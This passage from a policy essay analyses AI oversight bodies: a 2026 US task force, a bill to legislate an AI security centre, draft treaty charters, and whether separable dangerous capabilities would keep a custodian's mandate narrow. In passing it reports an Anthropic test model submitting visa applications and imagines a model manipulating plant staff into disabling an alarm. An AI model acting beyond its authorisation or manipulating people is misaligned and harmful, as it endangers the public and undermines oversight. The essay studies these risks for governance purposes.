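A few days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its heads are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Its leaders also include Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The centre's director is not among them, though the post had no permanent holder for most of 2026.

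The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover three areas of risk: cyberattacks and the protection of essential services, biological threats and other technology that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, and "model control and accountability". This list sets the report's subjects but doesn't limit what the task force may do. The last phrase could cover almost any question about how a company runs its models.

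Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The first case raised involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. The leaders could presumably ask Commerce for another letter if a company reported late, but attendees discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so it is unclear what else the leaders would do.

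The accord contained no dates, but the companies accepted some in early December after meeting the task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to convene the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promises are still voluntary, but in under ten weeks they went from general undertakings to a published schedule that the White House can publicly hold companies to.

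The 120 days end around 12 February 2027, before any auditor hired in December is likely to have reported. Someone will have to read the auditors' reports, and the task force will be the obvious choice. FATF also began as a temporary body, and its members repeatedly found reasons to renew it.

### The bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte thought this was too little money for the centre's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number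 of technical experts the centre could hire. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and an authorisation only permits later spending.

Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a larger draft. It would combine the centre's statute with rules on frontier model safety, limits on many state AI laws and monitoring of AI's effects on jobs. This package may be easier to pass because it offers something to more legislators. But they would also negotiate the centre's mandate alongside these other issues, which is how offices acquire tasks that their founders never considered.

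### Who made the changes

| Change | Who initiated it | Route | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute renamed, February 2025 | Technology secretary | Interpretation | Less on bias, more on crime |
| US centre's second name, June 2025 | Commerce secretary | Interpretation | New work on foreign models and foreign rules |
| Testing order, June 2026 | President | Law | New role for the NSA, none specified for the centre |
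| End of the centre's public reports, June 2026 | The administration, reportedly | None, since this narrowed its work | Less outside scrutiny |
| Centre's officials report to the White House, autumn 2026 | White House, after the commerce secretary's invitation | Use | Staff hired for one office serve another |
| Task force, October 2026 | President | Law | A new body with a loosely defined subject |

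The two ministers made their changes by describing the job differently. "Interpretation" is a loose term for this, because neither body had a statute to interpret.

The idea that agencies seek growth explains the American centre poorly. Its budget stayed flat while AI became one of the government's main concerns, and the public requests for more money came from a congressman and OpenAI. The idea explains the centre's rivals better. White House offices gained staff and influence, and an official who wanted the centre's work would be likely to complain about "coordination". The NSA also gained a role, though no public evidence shows whether it asked for one.

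Political leaders ordered or invited nearly everything in the table, which fits the second explanation, though the table would not show any private suggestions from officials. The explanation doesn't quite predict that American leaders, who had a specialist centre for testing AI, would give the most sensitive new work to other bodies. They may have wanted an agency with secure facilities and established authority, which the NSA had and a centre with about 30 staff did not. A custodian that held the most dangerous models would have both, so it might attract the extra tasks that the centre did not get.

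The record is only three years long, and one president made most of the American changes. It also comes from bodies that had no power to compel anyone. A company has little reason to fight over the mandate of an office it can ignore, and a politician with a grievance against a chatbot gains little by taking it to such an office. Ball's prediction about bored regulators applies only to regulators with some power over models, which neither institute had.

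These bodies also provide no evidence on whether law can keep a mandate narrow, because no legislature wrote their mandates. They do show how easily ministers can remake a body that has no statute. Boin and colleagues found that agencies created by order lasted a fraction as long as those created by Congress. The American centre has survived so far, but it has lost its name, its leaders and its public reports. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to close, but a president could still do most of what Trump did in 2026 unless the bill also protected the centre's right to publish and settled who its staff answer to.

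## Whether separable AI capabilities would keep a custodian's mandate narrow

Many of the agencies that outgrew their mandates worked with material that is hard to divide. A bank's records contain wages as well as drug money, and a store of foreigners' emails contains Americans' replies. Supporters of an AI custodian might hope for something tidier. If engineers could isolate the most dangerous capabilities, the custodian could lock those away and leave the rest of AI alone. The argument against relying on this hope runs as follows:

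1. If engineers can isolate the dangerous capabilities, a custodian can control them without controlling other AI.
2. Whether the custodian keeps to them depends on the people who run, fund and direct it.
3. The pressures on those people to widen its work are the same whether or not the capabilities are separable.
4. A custodian of separable capabilities may therefore still end up with a wide mandate.

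The conclusion is only that the mandate could widen. The stronger claim that separability does not affect the odds of widening would require the third premise to be completely true, and that premise is only partly true.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is sound, but nobody knows how far engineers can meet its condition. Scher and colleagues would limit training by computing power only because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A US Senate bill of September 2026 rests on a more optimistic view. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks.

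Fable and Mythos, one model with two levels of safeguards, were a partial test of whether AI capabilities can be separated. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if users could easily get round Fable's safeguards, Fable might pose much the same danger as the version Anthropic had judged too risky for the public. Even the filter that ended the dispute blocked some harmless requests.

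ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has drafted a British law that reflects its own doubts about whether dangerous AI capabilities can be separated from ordinary ones. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would require developers to filter out training data that improves listed dangerous skills. They would also have to manage unlisted abilities that improve the listed ones through shared techniques or knowledge. If hacking skill comes largely from ordinary programming skill, this duty would extend to ordinary programming.

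A mandate can stay narrow even if dangerous capabilities can't be separated from harmless ones, because it can be limited by purpose. Chemical weapons inspectors have kept to weapons, although chlorine and other chemicals also have peaceful uses.

The second premise has good support. An envelope is a clear technical line, but the CIA went from copying the outsides of letters to opening them within about a year. Designers can, however, build some institutional checks into the technology. In Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the countries would have to agree before anyone could unlock the full set. That would stop one government from seizing the model, but the same governments could still agree to give the project a second job.

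The third premise is the weak one, because some pressures do depend on separability. In Ball's story about bored regulators, teachers' unions turn to the safety office because it already oversees the general models that children learn from. If developers could remove the dangerous capabilities from a teaching model, the office would have no authority over it and the unions would have less reason to turn to it. But a president in a hurry would still want an agency with skilled staff and secure buildings, and a director with little to do would still want to look useful.

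Separability could even help widen the mandate. Suppose that removing some capability from every model would prevent 10 units of harm. Few legislators would support the removal if it also destroyed 50 units of useful work. If engineers could do it and lose only 1 unit, most legislators would support it, and they would probably go on to support removing another capability that does only 3 units of harm. They might start with pathogens and later add voice impersonation, then medical advice from unlicensed systems. As with the crimes on the money-laundering list, each addition might be worth making, and the custodian would gradually become the body that decides what AI may do.

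### What a clean line would prevent

Supporters of separability can still answer that a clean technical line makes overreach visible. If the law gives the custodian two sealed capabilities, an order about a third is plainly outside its powers, and a company's lawyer could show this to a judge without arguing at length over what "security" means. A clean line also removes the excuse export officials had for their open-ended clauses, which was the risk of evasion. If a developer can't hide a dangerous ability inside a harmless product, the custodian has no reason to control the harmless product. If Anthropic had been able to remove the hacking ability completely, the Commerce Department would have had little reason to restrict whole models.

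This reply is strong against widening by interpretation, which depends on vague boundaries. It is weaker against widening by law, since governments added terrorism and tax crimes to the money-laundering rules openly. It also does little about the reuse of data, because a line between capabilities doesn't show who is reading the inspection files. Visibility helps only if somebody can act on it. The order against Fable was widely known within hours, but it ended without a court ruling. Separability would probably make a custodian less likely to outgrow its mandate, but how much less depends heavily on its charter.

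### Who could widen the draft charters

Several organisations have published draft charters for AI bodies, and all give someone discretion over what the body covers. Scher and colleagues' agreement, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a technical body to run the controls and an Executive Council above it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

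If waiting would be a security risk, the technical body's director-general can immediately change the training thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research, and the size of chip cluster that governments must monitor. That size starts at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence, but the technical body can redefine what counts as restricted.

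This discretion exists because AI advances quickly. If past trends continue, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep stopping the same systems, a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years, which is below the level where monitoring now begins. The limits on research are meant to slow this trend, but the drafters expect some progress despite them. They also worry about overzealous officials imposing restrictions for little benefit, so they want the council to review the changes.

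Lowering a training threshold would widen what counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, because the draft says that unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Suppose a university trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which currently needs no approval. If the director-general lowered the monitoring threshold to 10<sup>21</sup>, the same work done without approval would count as such an attempt. The agreement lets members respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force. A government accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, but the definition includes no way to rebut the assumption.

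Leaving would be hard too. A country must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The drafters fear that one departure would start a race, which is a good reason for the rule. But members usually restrain an international body by threatening to leave, and here only a country willing to give up advanced AI could make that threat. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but only the council can amend the text. MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. If those two agreed on a wider mandate, the other members could object but not block it.

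*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads the power more widely, across a 15-member council. A simple majority, or eight members if everyone votes, can make an emergency change permanent, including one that brings more projects under control. Exempting a category such as medical AI takes two-thirds, or ten members if everyone votes.

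Forethought's draft treaty, by the philosopher William MacAskill, would have a group of democracies build AGI together. Members could train other models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP only with the project's approval. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty would take a two-thirds majority, but changing the compute threshold isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently change it alone. MacAskill accepts this degree of American control because he thinks it makes American membership more likely and decisions faster. He treats the treaty as interim, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That deadline would force members to reconsider what the project had become, but by then it might have a monopoly on AGI and be very hard to replace.

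ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the former US AI Safety Institute into an independent licensing agency. A board of experts would define the thresholds and the capabilities that need a licence, so the rules could adapt to new risks. Some prohibitions, such as the one on AI that improves other AI, would apply even to models below the thresholds. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would have to declare their purpose and sector. This is meant to stop developers from avoiding the rules for other uses by getting a dangerous general model approved for one narrow use. That loophole is real, but closing it this way would give the agency a role, from its first day, in every industry that uses such models.

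ControlAI's British bill leaves more to legislators. A minister could add a dangerous skill to the list only with Parliament's approval. The minister would also have to give Parliament a statement explaining why the precautions go no further than the threats require, and review that statement at least every six months. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the proposal as a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law.

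| Draft | Who can change what the body covers | Who else can use its information |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The director-general for 30 days, then the United States and China together | The United States and China receive everything, unfiltered |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The director-general for 30 days, then a majority of 15 council members | Members learn of a declared training run only if it breaks the treaty |
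| Forethought | A majority of votes, which the United States holds | No rule |
| ControlAI, US regulator | A board of experts | Intelligence and defence agencies could draw on its analysis |
| ControlAI, British bill | A minister, with Parliament's approval | Data from computing suppliers serve only the bill's own purposes |

The wording of an agency's purpose matters as much as its voting rules. The agency in Sanders' bill would protect the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders lists the ban on superintelligence as one part of that task. Job losses and biased hiring software are also dangers of AI, so the agency could expand its work a great deal without any change to its statute.

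A mandate limited to a short list of dangers can still be vague. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI in June 2026, that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan thinks a narrow mandate is easier to run in principle, but notes that there is no accepted way to measure the last two dangers and that the framework never defines "severe risk". Khan also warns that an "adaptive" institution is a discretionary one, open to constant influence from whichever company knows the most. American law already requires public notice, comment and stated reasons before an agency changes a binding rule, and Khan faults OpenAI for leaving that process out.

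### A custodian with two listed capabilities

Suppose a national custodian's legal mandate covers two AI capabilities: designing biological weapons and carrying out cyberattacks without human help. Assume that engineers can isolate both completely. The custodian keeps them in sealed systems that only licensed researchers may use, and no other model has them.

In a hypothetical case from the custodian's second year, an ordinary model persuades the night staff at a chemical plant to switch off an alarm, but a supervisor notices before anyone is hurt. Manipulating people isn't on the custodian's list of capabilities. If only legislators can amend the list, the custodian's director has to tell ministers that it has no legal power to act. Legislators may then write a broad new law while the public is frightened. If a board can add capabilities, as in ControlAI's American proposal, manipulation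 could be on the list within a week. But the board would need to define manipulation, and a definition that covers the plant could easily cover advertising and companion chatbots too.

A temporary power would let the custodian act for 30 days while legislators argued about the definition. They might narrow it as ControlAI's British bill does. The bill already lists manipulation, but ties it to serious harm and excludes opinions and other conduct that European human rights law protects as free expression.

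The law could instead define the danger by its size. In CounselStack's copy of California's law on frontier AI, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under that definition, the custodian could act on the plant if an explosion might have hurt more than 50 people. This fixes the purpose but leaves the method open, as the ban on chemical weapons does, though lawyers could argue for years about what might have happened. Separability doesn't help with this near miss, because the sealed systems worked perfectly and the danger came from elsewhere.

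Two years later, the interior ministry asks for the custodian's inspection data to investigate an online fraud. If the charter has no rule on sharing data, the director can agree, and would look obstructive by refusing. Under a clause like the one in the British bill, the director would have to refuse, and the ministry would need to ask Parliament to change the law. Under a clause like Scher and colleagues' rule on sharing, the government would already have the data. If the charter made the custodian delete its records after each inspection, the custodian would have little to hand over.

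Separability matters much more when the interior ministry requests the custodian's logs. A custodian of sealed systems might hold logs on 400 licensed researchers, while one that had to watch general models for signs of hacking might hold logs on 40 million users, which the ministry would find far more useful.

After five years, the finance ministry asks what it has bought for $100 million a year. Nobody has released a pathogen, but the director can't show that anyone would have done so without the custodian. If the budget is general, the director may offer to test models for fraud as well. If the law ties the money to the two listed capabilities, the ministry can only keep paying or cut the budget, and a deep cut could leave the custodian unable to do its job.

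If a custodian had to argue for its budget every year, separable capabilities would make its case harder, because sealed systems that nobody misuses give the staff little to show. Fees would avoid that argument, and ControlAI proposes them partly to ensure prompt action. But fees would also give the custodian a financial reason to widen its mandate. Ten companies paying $10 million each would cover the budget, and lowering the threshold to bring in five more would raise another $50 million. The law could require a yearly test in which outsiders hide a listed capability in a model and see whether the custodian finds it. The director would then have results to report without having to look for new work.

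### How small yearly chances add up

These events can be unlikely in any one year and still matter over a custodian's lifetime. Suppose that a narrow custodian has an 8 per cent chance of widening each year, a rate invented for illustration. Its chance of staying narrow for 15 years is 0.92 to the power of 15, or about 29 per cent, so the chance that it widens at least once is about 71 per cent.

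Mandates can also narrow again. Suppose that each year a narrow custodian has about an 8 per cent chance of widening, and a wide one has a 4 per cent chance of narrowing. If 200 of 300 such custodians are wide, about 8 widen and 8 narrow each year, so the proportions stay the same. In the long run, a custodian with these odds is wide two-thirds of the time.

| Yearly chance of widening | Yearly chance of narrowing | Widens at least once in 15 years | Wide after 15 years | Share of time wide in the long run |
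|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 71% | 57% | 67% |
| 4% | 4% | 46% | 36% | 50% |
| 4% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 33% |

If technically separating the AI's capabilities halved the yearly chance of widening, the custodian's mandate would still have nearly an even chance of widening within 15 years. Making the mandate easier to narrow again would not change that chance, but it would shorten the time the custodian spends with a wide mandate. Charters tend to lack provisions for this. Sunset clauses on added tasks would make narrowing more likely, as would a rule letting a minority of legislators force a vote on any addition.

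In the model, every year is alike, but a crisis can bring several additions to the mandate at once. A wide mandate may also become harder to narrow as more officials come to depend on the custodian, which would make the long-run figures worse.

### How AI may differ from the older cases

AI changes faster than chemicals or reactors do. The Scher draft provides for a conference every three years, and on past trends the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about 27-fold between conferences. A custodian that had to wait for each conference would soon be guarding against the wrong systems, so its charter would realistically have to allow some discretion. The same speed gives officials a constant reason to ask for more discretion and leaves legislators little time to check whether officials need it.

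A few general models serve many uses, so whoever can switch one off has some power over every business that relies on it. In June 2026, an order about foreigners' access to two models cut off everyone who used them. By contrast, a nuclear inspector who closes a fuel plant doesn't also shut down schools and law firms. Separability would reduce a custodian's power over these businesses more than any legal clause could, provided that the custodian could switch off only the sealed capabilities.

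The companies are also unusually rich. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) put Anthropic's value at more than $900 billion, so the company can afford to fight a government in court. According to a Miami Herald timeline (2026), it sued the Pentagon in March after officials labelled it a national security threat. But it complied with the export order in June, and within a week was reportedly drafting a joint risk framework with the White House.

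A large company may find it more profitable to help write the rules than to resist them. Khan notes that audits and compulsory evaluations add a cost for any start-up trying to reach the frontier. An established developer might therefore accept a wider mandate for the custodian that costs its smaller rivals more than it costs itself.

Finally, a custodian with a monopoly would have no rival agencies. A rival agency helped Truman refuse Hoover, and rivals also notice and complain when another agency expands. The Center for AI Safety observes that the US testing order of June 2026 avoided a monopoly by dividing the work among several security bodies.

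Scher and colleagues partly solve this by having the United States and China each run their own checks, using all the information the technical body has. The clause that gives both governments every inspection record therefore also lets each of them catch the technical body, or the other government, overstepping. A charter that withheld those records would protect people's data better, but the custodian would have fewer informed critics.
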